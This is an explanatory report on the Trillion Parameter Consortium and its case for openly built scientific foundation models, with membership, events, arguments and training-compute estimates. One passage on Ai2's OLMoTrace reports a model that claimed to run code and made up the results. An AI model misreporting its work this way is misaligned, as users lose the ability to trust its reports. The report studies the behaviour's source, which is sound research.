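# The Trillion Parameter Consortium's case for open, publicly built scientific foundation models

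## What the consortium is and what it set out to do

The Trillion Parameter Consortium (TPC) is an international network of national laboratories, supercomputing centres, universities and companies that work on very large AI models for science. Argonne National Laboratory, a US Department of Energy (DOE) laboratory near Chicago, founded it with the Barcelona Supercomputing Center and Japan's RIKEN research institute, and announced it on 10 November 2023. TPC's leaders believe science needs models that public institutions build in the open, with public computers and data, and that scientists should not have to depend entirely on commercial laboratories.

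The consortium's members own the supercomputers and the data. When Argonne trains a model on its own machine, as in its AuroraGPT project, that is Argonne's work, not the consortium's.

### Parameters, openness and computing power

The parameters in the name are the numbers a model learns in training, and their count is the usual measure of its size. TPC focuses on foundation models, which learn from broad data and which users can then adapt to many tasks. Most of the expense comes from pretraining, the first stage, when the model learns from a very large body of data. Developers measure text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words.

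"Open" has two meanings in this field, and the difference matters for science. The developer of an open-weight model publishes its learned parameters, or weights, so that anyone with enough hardware can download, run and adapt it. The training data and code may stay secret. The developer of a fully open model also releases the training data, the code and the records of the training run. If a fully open model answers a hard physics question correctly, a physicist can check whether the answer was already in the training data, whereas an open-weight model allows only indirect tests. Researchers also need everything in a fully open release to repeat the training with one ingredient changed.

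Two recent models, neither of them TPC's, show this difference. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has about 3 trillion parameters. Chieng (2026), in *How we deploy Trillion-parameter frontier models on Cerebras*, calls it open source, but downloadable weights alone make a model only open-weight. The Marin project goes further. Open Athena, in *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026), announced in September 2026 that it had begun training a model on 18 trillion tokens. The public can follow the run, and the project's policy is to open every code pipeline, experiment and training log. The team also published a forecast of the model's score on a standard benchmark, months before pretraining was due to end on 1 December.

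Marin's model is a mixture-of-experts model with 535 billion parameters, of which only 23 billion, a little over 4%, are active for each piece of text. Training cost depends far more on the number of active parameters than on the total, so the total alone isn't enough to estimate the cost of training a trillion-parameter model.

The unit of that expense is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on a computer. Engineers count the total FLOP in a training run, and they give a machine's speed in FLOP per second. An exascale computer performs at least 10^18 operations per second on standard high-precision arithmetic. At exactly that rate, without a pause, it would get through about 2.6 × 10^24 operations in 30 days. (AI training mostly uses lower-precision arithmetic, which the same machines do faster, though no real training run keeps a machine at its top speed.)

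### The founding announcement

Brookhaven National Laboratory's *New International Consortium Formed to Create Trustworthy and Reliable Generative AI Models* (2023) reprints Argonne's announcement in full. The founders gave TPC three aims: to build an open community of researchers who share methods, tools and workflows for large models in science; to start and coordinate projects, on a voluntary basis, so that groups did not duplicate each other's work; and to create a global network of resources and expertise. The first work area was preparing high-quality training data, with teams for particular sciences. Another covered model design, performance, training and applications, and the last covered problems common to all of these, such as how to evaluate a model for bias, trustworthiness and alignment with its intended goals.

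In the announcement, the founders wrote that only the largest commercial AI systems were approaching a trillion parameters in late 2023. They said that training a state-of-the-art model of that size would take "months of dedicated time" on an exascale machine, so only the largest supercomputers could do it. They concluded that such work called for large teams from many institutions.

They gave no calculation for this claim, and the announcement does not specify how much data the model would learn from, which machine would train it, or whether all trillion parameters would be active at once. The Marin figures show how much that last point can matter. The claim is best read as an argument about organisation, since public supercomputers serve many users and using one for months takes a lot of institutional backing. The remark about the frontier is also out of date, because Kimi K3 has three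 trillion parameters and anyone can download it.

The founders of the Trillion Parameter Consortium (TPC) offered "a venue in which multiple large model-building initiatives can collaborate", with enough flexibility for each initiative to keep its own goals. They did not promise to build one giant model together, though the name may suggest it. Brookhaven, for instance, took part in both shared work and a separate model project. Its researcher Shantenu Jha would co-lead a TPC working group on pretraining and computing performance, while his colleague Shinjae Yoo worked with another member, the Princeton Plasma Physics Laboratory, on the two labs' own foundation model for fusion.

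Later statements of purpose have been more ambitious. At TPC's 2025 conference, Neeraj Kumar, chief data scientist at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, described the single objective as democratising access to the most powerful AI models, according to AIwire's *Agentic AI Sets the Tone at TPC25's Hackathon and Tutorial Plenary Session* (2025). The European Union's research database, CORDIS, describes a still higher ambition, to produce openly available language models that rival the largest private ones. It is easier to tell whether such models exist than whether the consortium has succeeded as a venue, which depends on whether its members' separate projects went better than they would have alone.

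### Members, governance and money

The announcement named 59 founding partners, including 13 DOE laboratories and ten companies: AMD, Cerebras, Fujitsu, HPE, Intel, Kotoba Technologies, Microsoft, NVIDIA, SambaNova and Together AI. Soon afterwards, the University of Utah's SCI Institute reported in *TPC Announced with Founding Partners* that the community had over 500 people from nearly 70 organisations in a shared Slack workspace. By March 2025 the consortium had 82 member organisations and over 1,400 participants, according to BigDATAwire's *The Trillion Parameter Consortium (TPC) Has Cleared the Tower* (2025), though the same article elsewhere gives the number of participants as over 1,200.

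Two sources give different counts of the consortium's participants for May 2026. Slides from the Trillion Parameter Consortium, *Accelerating AI for Science and Engineering At Scale*, give 2,000 participants from over 100 organisations, although they name only 89 organisations. Argonne National Laboratory's *Trillion Parameter Consortium 2026* (2026) also gives more than 100 organisations, but only about 800 active participants. Both counts of people may be right, if the larger one includes everyone who ever signed up. The smaller is probably the better guide to how many take part.

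Membership is open to "all qualified organizations" worldwide, and TPC says it has run no real recruitment campaign. The 2026 member list includes 18 companies. Most of them sell chips, computers or cloud services (AWS, Google Cloud and Groq have joined since the founding), so they stand to gain if public laboratories train very large models. OpenAI and Anthropic are not on the list. Members also manage nine of the ten fastest supercomputers on the ranking TPC uses. But a laboratory can belong to the consortium without setting aside any machine time for it, so this does not quite support BigDATAwire's conclusion that TPC has the computing capability to create its own foundation models.

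BigDATAwire describes a light structure. An executive committee sets strategy and oversees memberships. Its members are Rick Stevens of Argonne, Satoshi Matsuoka of RIKEN and Mateo Valero of the Barcelona Supercomputing Center. Stevens is also one of the best-known advocates of open scientific models. A planning team runs the calendar and proposes working groups, and a technical steering group tries to keep them from duplicating one another's work. Initial terms last 12 to 18 months. The executive director is Charlie Catlett, a computer scientist at Argonne and the University of Chicago.

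TPC appears to have published no budget or schedule of membership fees, and its visible support comes mostly event by event. RIKEN, for example, backed a hackathon in Kobe. The European Union pays for EuroTPC, a European coordination office. For its 2026 conference, TPC offered sponsorships at several levels, including one for lanyards. A copy of the conference website lists Argonne, Berkeley Lab, Oak Ridge, RIKEN and the quantum-computing company Quantinuum as sponsors. The trade publisher Tabor Communications (2025) worked with TPC to produce and promote the first conference. Tabor also publishes BigDATAwire and AIwire, so their favorable coverage of TPC is not independent.

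### Hackathons and conferences

As a body, TPC mostly holds meetings. SupercomputingAsia's *Trillion Parameter Consortium (TPC)* gives the programme of an early one, in Sydney in February 2024: a day of tutorials, a morning hackathon on language models for science, and discussions of data, model architecture and federated learning. In federated learning, several institutions train a model together without handing over their data, so it appeals to laboratories that cannot share theirs. A European kickoff followed in June 2024. RIKEN (2025) reported that nearly 60 people attended the Kobe hackathon in March 2025, which had sessions on evaluation, model architecture and problems in the life sciences.

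The first all-hands conference, TPC25, took place in San Jose, California, on 28–31 July 2025. AIwire reported that over 130 people came to the opening session of its hackathon and tutorials, where teams could use pooled computing credits from Nvidia and Cerebras. The organisers promised complete transparency on code, data and evaluation methods, and expected every participant to share results with the group. Vivek Natarajan of Google DeepMind, a commercial laboratory, gave the keynote that morning. He presented AI co-scientist, a system of cooperating agents (AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves) built on Google's Gemini 2.0 model. Outsiders could use it only through a programme for trusted testers. The organisers hoped that several of the conference's informal meetups would grow into working groups, according to a preview in BigDATAwire (2025).

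TPC26 followed in Baltimore from 31 May to 3 June 2026. TPC expected 500 people and planned 40 breakout sessions in eight parallel tracks, seven tutorials, an exhibition and a job fair. Dario Gil, the DOE's Under Secretary for Science, gave the main keynote, on the Genesis Mission, the US government's AI programme for science. MCML's *The Trillion Parameter Consortium* (2026) advertised a day of recorded and live sessions that the Leibniz Supercomputing Centre in Garching, near Munich, arranged for people who could not travel. A third TPC workshop at ISC, a supercomputing conference in Hamburg, was due on 26 June. Emani's *Call for Submissions* (2026) listed training frontier-scale models on supercomputers first among the workshop's topics.

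### Six possible joint projects

At TPC25, the leaders also discussed what the consortium might do as one body. The Trillion Parameter Consortium's *TPC Breakout Descriptions* (2025) lists six candidate initiatives. The consortium took these to a meeting in Chicago that September, which had room for 50 to 60 people, and encouraged only people who wanted to help lead an initiative to attend. It planned to develop and evaluate each candidate, then advance it at quarterly hackathons, starting in Osaka in January 2026.

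The Osaka event looks more like a two-day track of talks than a hackathon, judging by the host conference's timetable, SCA/HPCAsia's *Full Program*. The joint initiatives had only one hour on the first day for a welcome and four talks. SCA/HPCAsia's *Event Report* (2026) confirms that the track took place but gives no results from it. The most useful evidence for the following months is Argonne National Laboratory's (2026) list of the TPC26 sessions it took part in.

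| Initiative | What the leaders proposed | What followed in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Data and shared computing | A common store of scientific training data, with infrastructure for training and adapting models | No separate talk in Osaka; a TPC26 session on data workflows, agents and frameworks |
| Open frontier model | A frontier-scale open model, trained on that data with partners' computers | A talk in Osaka by Rio Yokota; no released model found |
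| Open frontier AI system | Reasoning models joined to specialised models, simulators and experiments | A talk in Osaka on agentic AI, the nearest match; many TPC26 sessions on agents |
| Software | Middleware for building complex models and systems | No separate talk in Osaka; the same TPC26 session as for data |
| Challenge applications | Scientific and industrial problems to drive and test the first three | A talk in Osaka by Valerie Taylor, who also led a TPC26 session on scientific drivers |
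| Evaluation suite | Open tools and benchmarks for scientific skill, reasoning and safety | A talk in Osaka by Franck Cappello; two sessions and a tutorial at TPC26 |

Session titles suggest that evaluation, applications and agents still had advocates, but the titles don't show how much the groups built. Argonne's list also leaves out sessions that other members ran on their own.

The open frontier model bears most directly on the consortium's case. Yokota, a professor at the Institute of Science Tokyo who advocated for it, co-developed two Japanese language models, Swallow and LLM-jp. But no model was found that TPC has built and released as a group, and neither the 2025 plan nor the Osaka timetable includes a schedule for one or a commitment of computing time. Part of the difficulty may be that the model was supposed to be trained on the shared data collection, which had to come first.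 No talk in Osaka was devoted to that collection.

Under the proposal for a frontier AI system, the consortium would start with the best closed models and include the open one "eventually". This is sensible engineering, but it is odd for a consortium with misgivings about dependence on commercial laboratories to begin with their products.

The hackathons have stayed close to the founders' idea of a venue. For the one in Garching on 9–11 September 2026, the Leibniz centre (LRZ) offered 38 places and asked team leaders to bring a problem of their own. Mentors would then help each team build a first prototype or make existing software run faster on large machines.

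## The arguments for public, open models and for relying on others

In slides, conference talks and project documents, TPC's leaders and members have argued for public, open models on four grounds: reproducibility, scientific fit, sovereignty and access. These arguments come from different sources and don't all support the same kind of openness, though people often treat them as one. Some people think public laboratories should instead use commercial models and work with the companies that make them. Others think the laboratories should adapt existing open-weight models and put their own effort into smaller models for particular sciences.

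### Four arguments for building in public

Scientists expect to be able to repeat one another's work. In the Trillion Parameter Consortium's early kickoff slides, *Generative AI for Science*, the organisers listed "reproducible behavior and results" among their goals. Individual members took the argument further. In *Trillion Parameter AI Serving Infrastructure for Scientific Discovery*, Hudson, Pauloski and colleagues (2023), including Stevens, observed that a research model has to improve over time while its old versions stay available. They proposed that public computing centres host such models and keep the successive versions, which would take a great deal of storage for models this large.

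A company that serves a closed model over the internet can change or retire it, and users then cannot rerun their earlier work. Governments can also withdraw models. The US government abruptly withdrew two of Anthropic's, Fable and Mythos, around June 2026, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese start-up Moonshot unveils ‘world’s largest’ open AI model Kimi K3* (2026). Fable was probably unavailable only briefly, since Fortune's *Moonshot’s Kimi K3 pushes Chinese AI into Fable-level territory* (2026) described Fable 5 as widely available in mid-July. But a researcher halfway through a long series of runs would still have had to stop.

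Saved weights would solve that problem, but they would not show what data the model had learned from. In a talk covered by AIwire's *From Trust to Scale in LLMs* (2025), Franck Cappello, who works on evaluation at Argonne, said that scientists know very well how telescopes and microscopes work, whereas an AI model is "still a black box". He also warned that developers may have trained a model on the same questions that testers use. His group's answer is four kinds of test: multiple-choice questions, open questions, controlled laboratory-style trials, and large-scale observation of researchers using the model. Trust does not depend entirely on openness, because testers could run all of these on a closed model, but they couldn't search its training data for the test questions.

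Access to a model's training data lets outsiders search for possible sources of its answers. *OLMoTrace* (2025) describes a tool for doing this from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a founding member of TPC, which works with Ai2's fully open OLMo models. For each part of an answer, the tool finds the longest run of text that also appears word for word in the training data, then displays the source documents. It searches more than three billion documents and takes about 4.5 seconds for a typical answer, according to AIwire's *TPC25 Highlights AI’s Expanding Role* (2025). Ai2's Jiacheng Liu described using it on a model that had claimed to run code and made up the results. The tool found training dialogues in which a student had supplied results without running anything, a plausible source of the behavior. The tool misses paraphrases, and a match does not prove that the model relied on that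 document. Outsiders cannot run even this limited search if the developer keeps the training data secret, even if they can download the model's weights.

The argument from scientific fit is that laboratories have data and problems that companies lack. It goes back to Argonne's founding announcement, in which Stevens described teams preparing "enormous collections of previously untapped scientific data". The kickoff slides contained a plan for about 30 trillion tokens, made up of general text, code and four groups of scientific material of one to five trillion tokens each. Much of the scientific material is not prose, so the organisers suggested pairing it with text. A genetic record would give the organism, the gene's name and a description of its function, followed by the DNA and protein sequences. A scientist could then ask about the gene by name, and the model might connect the name with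 the sequence.

In *AuroraGPT*, a 2024 talk on Argonne's own model, Ian Foster described a prototype his colleagues had built. It fetched abstracts mentioning a particular peptide (a short chain of amino acids) and prompted ChatGPT to identify which organism the peptide acted on. They wanted a model with deeper knowledge of peptides and "to be able to make millions of such requests". At Oak Ridge, Prasanna Balaprakash's team deliberately chose types of data "where industry will not play a major role", such as nuclear fusion simulations, which track changes across space and time.

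These are good reasons for public laboratories to train models, but they don't show that the models need a trillion parameters. The Earth-system models that Balaprakash described had up to 10 billion. Foster later argued in *Trillion-Parameter Foundation Models as Discovery Accelerators* that trillion-parameter models tuned for science can speed up discovery, but only within a platform that connects them to tools, data, supercomputers and robots.

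Sovereignty here means that an institution or country can run and keep a model without anyone else's permission. The kickoff slides contain no argument for sovereignty. Hudson and colleagues mention "data and model sovereignty" only in passing, as a benefit of running software on one's own machines. European members and their funder make the argument most clearly. CORDIS describes EuroTPC, the European coordination office, as a way to reinforce Europe's leadership in "human-centric and sovereign AI".

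The AI Alliance, a separate coalition of more than 200 organisations, sets a stricter standard in its *Project Tapestry · Workshop Report* (2026): "There is no meaningful sovereignty without frontier performance." That seems right for a government that fears losing access to the best tools, but it is too strong for a laboratory running a ten-year experiment, which may care more about keeping the same model than about having the best one.

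The consortium itself also argues for wider access. According to AIwire, one of TPC's stated objectives is to make computing infrastructure, data sets and teaching materials available to more scientists and engineers. Rio Yokota gave the example of Japan's LLM-jp consortium, which pools the resources of universities, government centres and companies to train models of up to 172 billion parameters. One wrong setting in a training run can mean "a million dollars' worth wasted", he said, so it helps to tell other teams quickly what went wrong. Outside TPC, Stanford HAI's *Universities Must Reclaim AI Research for the Public Good* makes a similar argument for universities and public institutions, which can put openness and training ahead of shareholders' returns.

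However, running a free model still requires computing hardware. Stevens estimated that an AI assistant working about a hundred times faster than a person would take two to four GPUs (the chips that do most AI computing) for each scientist, according to AIwire's *TPC 2025 Session Overview* (2025). On that estimate, Argonne's Aurora supercomputer, which has 63,744 GPUs, could serve about 16,000 to 32,000 scientists if it did nothing else.

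### Using the commercial laboratories' models

The first argument for relying on companies is that they have more money to spend on AI. In *Exemplar Use Cases of Foundation Models* (2025), a committee of the US National Academies, which advise the government on science, reported that leading companies each back their AI work with between $10 billion and more than $75 billion, while the DOE spent about $1.7 billion on its Frontier and Aurora supercomputers combined. Staff are also hard to find, because AI skills command a 23% wage premium, according to the committee's *Strategic Considerations and Directions for Department of Energy Foundation Models* (2025). The same report found that the laboratories' internal research funds take at least a year to get a project started, which the committee thought could be long enough to miss a major development.

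Commercial systems have also produced scientific results. Google DeepMind's AI co-scientist, which Vivek Natarajan presented at TPC25, divides the work of forming hypotheses among several agents. Some propose ideas from recent papers, and others debate those ideas or check them against data. A ranking agent then scores the ideas for novelty, testability, likely impact and safety, and runs a tournament between them.

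AIwire reported three cases from the talk. For acute myeloid leukaemia, the system proposed three existing drugs, one of which strongly inhibited tumour cells in laboratory tests. Work with Stanford led to a treatment for liver fibrosis that cut one kind of cellular damage by 91% in organoids, small pieces of tissue grown in a laboratory. The system also came close, in two days, to reproducing an unpublished finding on antimicrobial resistance from Imperial College London, and the lead researcher asked Google whether it had accessed his private files.

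None of this evidence comes from patients, and Natarajan was presenting his own company's product. But the results date from 2025 and rely on Gemini 2.0, now an old model, so they probably understate what commercial systems can do today. They also show that a general model can be useful in biology even if no public laboratory trained it.

Public laboratories are already working with private companies. The National Academies cite a collaboration between Los Alamos National Laboratory and OpenAI. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Models Team Fact Sheet* for the Genesis Mission describes co-design with American industry as a "core tenet". In the kickoff slides, TPC's founders also proposed using two commercial models, GPT-4 and Claude 2, to help write test questions.

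Advocates of public models reply that companies decide who may use their best work. Google opened the co-scientist only to trusted testers, because each run took so much computing. A company can also keep its strongest model for its own staff, and a public laboratory has no right to it unless a contract provides one. On reproducibility, Natarajan answered that the system saves a full record of its steps, which reviewers can read. The record helps them follow the reasoning, but they would still need Google's permission to run the system again.

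### Adapting open weights and building narrower models

The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, advised the DOE on how to combine general and scientific AI in *A response to Partnerships for Transformational Artificial Intelligence Models*. It recommended working with commercial laboratories or focused research organisations on custom models, but proposed keeping most models trained on specialised data separate, as tools for a general reasoning model to use. For example, a reasoning model planning a battery experiment could send a candidate material to a materials model and use the predicted properties to choose the next candidate.

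The foundation gave several reasons for this design. Scientific and general models improve on different timetables, so engineers should be able to replace one without retraining the other. Many scientific models have assumptions about their subject built into their structure, which makes them hard to fit inside a language model. Training everything together takes a lot of computing and may weaken abilities the combined model already had. The foundation made an exception for mathematics and other symbolic fields, where reasoning is the task. It also wanted the DOE to review the approach after a year.

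Weather forecasting provides a strong argument for matching the model to the problem. The National Academies describe a narrow model with 1.3 billion parameters, little more than a thousandth of the trillion in TPC's name, that outperforms traditional numerical forecasts while using less computing power. Its developers trained the model, which is named Aurora but is unrelated to Argonne's computer, on more than a million hours of geophysical data.

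The Foundation for American Innovation does not discuss open-weight models, and its advice is far from TPC's ideal of openness. It wants priority access to DOE data for American companies and controls on foreign access to models trained on that data. But its tool design would work just as well with an open-weight model at the centre, and Argonne already has most of what that design needs. According to Business Wire, Argonne's inference service offers researchers open models from Google, Meta and OpenAI alongside AuroraGPT and specialised scientific models. Adapted models can also be small. Stevens praised a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model, adapted from an open Chinese one, that he could run on his laptop.

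### What Kimi K3 changes

In July 2025 Stevens called the trillion-parameter Chinese model Kimi K2 "a milestone" for TPC, whose founders had imagined open scientific models of that size. Its successor, Kimi K3, followed a year later, with 2.8 trillion parameters according to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3 Tech Blog* and 2.7 trillion according to Fortune. Kimi K3 ranked fourth in the world on one index of general ability, a little behind Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Yicai Global's *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model*.

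With Kimi K3, scientists now have an open model of this size. A laboratory can download the weights, keep them and rerun an experiment years later, and neither Moonshot nor a government can switch off its copy. This resolves much of the concern about sovereignty and about half of the concern about reproducibility. The laboratory does need a lot of hardware, since the weights alone fill 2.8 terabytes of memory even at one byte per parameter.

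Moonshot released Kimi K3's weights, a technical report and its core infrastructure technology, but Yicai Global's list of the released materials does not include the training data. Researchers therefore cannot trace the model's answers to their sources. They also have no say in how future models are built. "Open weights alone do not make pretraining participatory", according to the AI Alliance's *Project Tapestry* (2026), since a few companies still choose the data and the design. A laboratory that has Kimi K3 can keep it for good, but it has no right to its successor. If Moonshot stopped publishing weights, the laboratory's model would gradually fall behind.

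TPC's case is therefore narrower and more expensive to act on, because it now has to rest on fully open models and on keeping the skill to train new ones. Open weights alone won't set a public project apart, even though the U.S. Department of Energy (2026) promised them for its new scientific models, and the company Arcee promises them for the trillion-parameter-class model it is building with the department.

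### The National Academies' answer

The National Academies' committee thought that the DOE should develop models of its own, because private interests would not meet the government's needs in science and national security. In its view, public and private efforts "complement each other and can leverage each other". It also advised against competing directly in general-purpose models, partly because it estimated that a model like GPT-4 would occupy Aurora for about 200 days. The committee saw five advantages for the DOE:

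- a world-class workforce in computational science;
- large-scale computing hardware intended for science;
- unique experimental facilities, and charge of open, controlled and classified data;
- the ability to take on long-term problems with high risks and high rewards;
- scientific data that others could not easily reproduce, and that synthetic data could extend.

TPC usually argues from scientific fit and openness together, but the two arguments can conflict over data. Some of the DOE's most distinctive data, such as the archives of nuclear weapons tests, includes material that it cannot publish. A model trained on that material might suit the department's scientists very well, but it could not be fully open, and even releasing its weights might leak secrets. The committee raised the possibility of federated learning with a mathematical guarantee against leaks. It warned that without such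 a guarantee, some kinds of model may be incompatible with the DOE's mission.

### Weights that nobody can recall

Besides secrecy, a developer may withhold a model's weights because it cannot take them back after publishing them. Anyone with a copy can retrain the model to remove its safeguards, and the developer can neither see how they use it nor stop them. A company that serves a closed model can block an abusive user or correct a fault for everyone at once. The risk of publishing weights is greater for a model with specialist training in biology or chemistry.

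TPC's organisers acknowledged the problem in their kickoff slides. They noted that early versions of a model may not be safe to release, and called for a formal process of "evaluation, testing, assessment" before any general or open release. They described this as work still to do. Testing makes a bad release less likely, but it doesn't fully answer the objection, because testers can miss a danger that is discovered only after release, when it is too late.

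Advocates of openness can also argue that releasing one more open-weight model adds little risk because strong ones, such as Kimi K3, already exist. That may be true of general abilities, but it is less convincing for a scientific model, which is meant to provide knowledge that Kimi K3 lacks. A more cautious option would be to host a risky model at public computing centres, which, as Hudson and colleagues noted, already check users' identities and set quotas. Scientists could use the model and public institutions would control it, but nobody outside the centres could download it.

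### Where the positions part

In practice the three positions overlap a lot. Stevens wants an open platform in which large reasoning models, hosted locally or in the cloud, work with simulation codes and specialised models. The Foundation for American Innovation recommends a technically similar approach. Almost everyone accepts that laboratories will use some commercial models and train some of their own.

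TPC's founders planned to mix the scientific data into the pretraining of a very large model, while the foundation would mostly leave it in separate tools. An experiment could largely settle which approach works better. Researchers would train two similar models, one with the scientific data from the start and one without, give the second model specialised tools, and compare the two on real research problems.

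The value of inspecting a model's training data is harder to measure. Laboratories can start from Kimi K3 and skip the cost of pretraining if saved weights and careful testing are enough for good science, but they need a fully open model if scientists have to trace answers to their sources.

The remaining dispute is about who will supply the next model. People who would rely on others expect companies to keep selling access or publishing weights on terms that public laboratories can accept. TPC's supporters want to be able to carry on if that stops, so they would use months of supercomputer time to build a model, even though it may well be worse than the one a company sells.

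## Whether public laboratories can build such models

Training a trillion-parameter model could take a large public supercomputer from about a week to nearly four years, depending mostly on how many parameters the model uses for each token and how fast the machine runs in practice. Calculations can narrow this range, and the models that laboratories have already trained show what other obstacles they face.

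### How much arithmetic a model needs

Engineers estimate the cost of pretraining with a simple rule:

total FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters used per token × tokens

The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each training token. When a model processes a token, each parameter in use takes part in one multiplication and one addition. The computer then works backwards through the model to calculate how to adjust each parameter, which takes about four more operations. The rule ignores some smaller computations, and it doesn't cover failed runs or anything after pretraining.

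Argonne's AuroraGPT-7B has about 7 billion parameters and was trained on 2 trillion tokens, so the rule gives 8.4 × 10^22 FLOP. At 10^18 FLOP per second, the minimum speed of an exascale machine, that would take 84,000 seconds, or just under a day. The table repeats the calculation for three larger models. One is dense, meaning it uses all its parameters for every token. Another is a hypothetical mixture-of-experts model that uses about 4.3% of its parameters for each token, the same share as Marin's model.

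| Model | Parameters used per token | Tokens | Total FLOP | Time at 10^18 FLOP per second | Time at 10^19 FLOP per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AuroraGPT-7B | 7 billion | 2 trillion | 8.4 × 10^22 | 23 hours | 2.3 hours |
| Marin 535B | 23 billion | 18 trillion | 2.5 × 10^24 | 29 days | 3 days |
| Trillion-parameter mixture of experts | 43 billion | 20 trillion | 5.2 × 10^24 | 60 days | 6 days |
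| Dense trillion-parameter model | 1 trillion | 20 trillion | 1.2 × 10^26 | 3.8 years | 4.6 months |

According to Huxiu's *斯坦福大学启动Marin项目，训练5350亿参数大模型并全程公开训练过程* (2026), the Marin team planned on 18.75 trillion tokens and about 2.7 × 10^24 FLOP. The rule gives 2.6 × 10^24 FLOP for that many tokens, which is close enough to this independent figure for this purpose.

TPC's founders claimed that training would take months on an exascale machine. That is true of the dense model at the faster speed and the mixture-of-experts model at the slower one. The claim was reasonable, but a lot depends on which speed is realistic.

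### How fast Aurora runs

The National Academies' committee did not explain how it estimated that Aurora would need about 200 days to train a model like GPT-4. Just before the estimate, it gave Aurora's speed in high-precision arithmetic as 1.01 exaflops, or 1.01 × 10^18 FLOP per second. At that speed, Aurora would do about 1.7 × 10^25 operations in 200 days. OpenAI has never published the number of operations used to train GPT-4, but outsiders commonly estimate about 2 × 10^25. The committee therefore probably used the high-precision speed, so its estimate is probably much too long.

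Each of Aurora's 63,744 GPUs can do up to 458 trillion operations per second in 16-bit arithmetic, the usual kind for AI training, so together they could in theory reach 2.9 × 10^19. Hatanpää, Ku and colleagues (2025), most of whom worked at Argonne, report in *AERIS* that they trained a weather model at about a third of that rate. They used 10,080 of Aurora's 10,624 nodes (a node is a single computer within the larger machine) and sustained 1.021 × 10^19 operations per second, including the time spent loading data and communicating. At that speed, the committee's 200-day job would take about 20 days.

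A language model may well run slower than AERIS. AERIS divides its map of the world into small windows and does much of its calculation within each one, so the GPUs have less data to exchange. In a mixture-of-experts language model, each token has to go to whichever GPUs hold the parts of the model it needs, and that traffic is irregular. Speed varied a lot even among versions of AERIS. A version with 40 billion parameters set the record, while one with 80 billion reached 5.27 × 10^18 operations per second on 8,320 nodes.

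The record was also a test of speed. The team's forecasts matched or beat a leading European forecasting system, but they came from a version with only 1.3 billion parameters.

*An Engineering Journey Training Large Language Models at Scale on Alps* (Coles, Schuppli and colleagues, 2026) describes the training of Apertus, a fully open model with 70 billion parameters, on Switzerland's Alps supercomputer. The measured speed on 4,096 GPUs was about 723 tokens per second per GPU. By the rule of 6, that is about 1.2 × 10^18 FLOP per second in total, using well under half of the machine's 10,752 GPUs of that type. At that rate, the 4,096 GPUs would take about three years to train the dense trillion-parameter model and about seven weeks to train the mixture-of-experts one.

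A figure of twenty days would weaken the committee's argument against competing in general-purpose models, though GPT-4 dates from 2023 and the leading companies have since advanced well beyond it. The committee added that DeepSeek, a Chinese company, may have made training about ten times more efficient, which would make the DOE's existing machines more competitive.

### What members and others have trained

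The next table applies the same rule to five completed runs. TPC as a body did none of them.

| Model | Who trained it, and where | Parameters used per token | Tokens | Total FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mula-220B | Intel, on Aurora | 10 billion | 0.1 trillion | 6 × 10^21 |
| Mula-7B | Intel, on Aurora | 1.3 billion | 4 trillion | 3.1 × 10^22 |
| AuroraGPT-7B | Argonne, on Aurora | 7 billion | 2 trillion | 8.4 × 10^22 |
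| Marin 535B | Open Athena, on rented Nvidia chips | 23 billion | 18 trillion | 2.5 × 10^24 |
| Apertus 70B | Swiss AI Initiative, on Alps | 70 billion | about 15 trillion | about 6 × 10^24 |

(The token count for Apertus is an estimate from its speed and the 6 million GPU-hours it used.)

AuroraGPT is the project closest to TPC's original idea, and Argonne pays for it from internal research funds. Stevens and Foster planned a series of models from 8 billion to 400 billion or more parameters, each meant to help them design the next. Their team has finished at least one, AuroraGPT-7B, using a modified version of Meta's Llama 3 design. In September 2025 Foster's colleague Rajeev Thakur listed four variants of AuroraGPT that Argonne's researchers could use. The project appears not to have published the finished model's benchmark scores or weights, and no larger AuroraGPT model was found.

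The whole run would take less than a day at 10^18 FLOP per second, so the machine's speed can't explain this. Software and data took more effort. According to Foster's team, the program at first needed an hour to index the 2 trillion tokens, which they cut to two minutes, and early runs were unstable. They also had to adapt tools to work on different makes of chip.

The scientific data needed still more preparation. Thakur described plans to use about 100 million papers, which the team had to convert from PDF files and check for duplicates. But his list also includes a general collection that alone contains 2 trillion tokens. If AuroraGPT-7B was trained only on that collection, it does not yet test whether scientific data makes a better model, which was one of the project's main questions.

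The largest language model in these runs on Aurora, Mula-220B, has 220 billion parameters and came from Intel, which made the machine's GPUs. *Scalable Pretraining of Large Mixture of Experts Language Models* (Vooturi, Kalamkar and colleagues, 2026) describes the training. All four authors work for Intel, and they thank Argonne for access to the computer. When they used 32 times as many GPU tiles, going from 384 to 12,288 (each GPU has two), the system did about 29 times as much work, which is about 90% of the ideal speed-up.

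This is good evidence that a large language model can spread across Aurora efficiently, but the test used less than a tenth of the machine, and the 90% figure is relative to the speed on 384 tiles, so it does not measure absolute speed. Mula-220B is also unfinished. Intel stopped training it after 100 billion tokens because it only wanted to demonstrate scaling, and the run used about a fourteenth as much computing as AuroraGPT-7B.

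Intel finished training two smaller models on all 4 trillion tokens of an open data set from Ai2. Mula-7B, a mixture-of-experts model, averaged 67.0% on nine standard benchmarks, against 68.5% for Ai2's own model of the same design, which was trained on 1.3 passes through the data. Mula-1B, a dense model that used the same amount of computing as Mula-7B, averaged 60.3%, which supports the choice of a mixture of experts.

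Ai2 had also published intermediate versions of its model, so Vooturi and colleagues could compare the two models' progress during training and confirm that their software worked properly. This check, a practical benefit of fully open models, would not have been possible with the final weights alone.

Apertus is the strongest result from a public machine. EPFL, ETH Zurich and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre led the work, and the last two are TPC members. Pretraining ran from March to early August 2025, and the partners released the model, its data pipelines and its code that September. Training Apertus took slightly more computation than the hypothetical trillion-parameter mixture of experts would. A public centre has therefore supplied enough computation to train such a model, although a trillion parameters would need more memory and put more strain on the network.

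The engineers ran into several technical problems. Other users' jobs slowed the shared storage, so they moved the training data to faster flash drives. An operating system fault that had had a fix since 2022 kept crashing nodes. Another fault filled GPU memory with cached files. A bug in Nvidia's compiler made large jobs almost certain to fail at startup. Later, during reinforcement learning (a stage after pretraining in which a model learns from scores on its own answers), they found a software conflict that had a 0.6% chance of occurring in small runs and about a 78% chance on 256 nodes.

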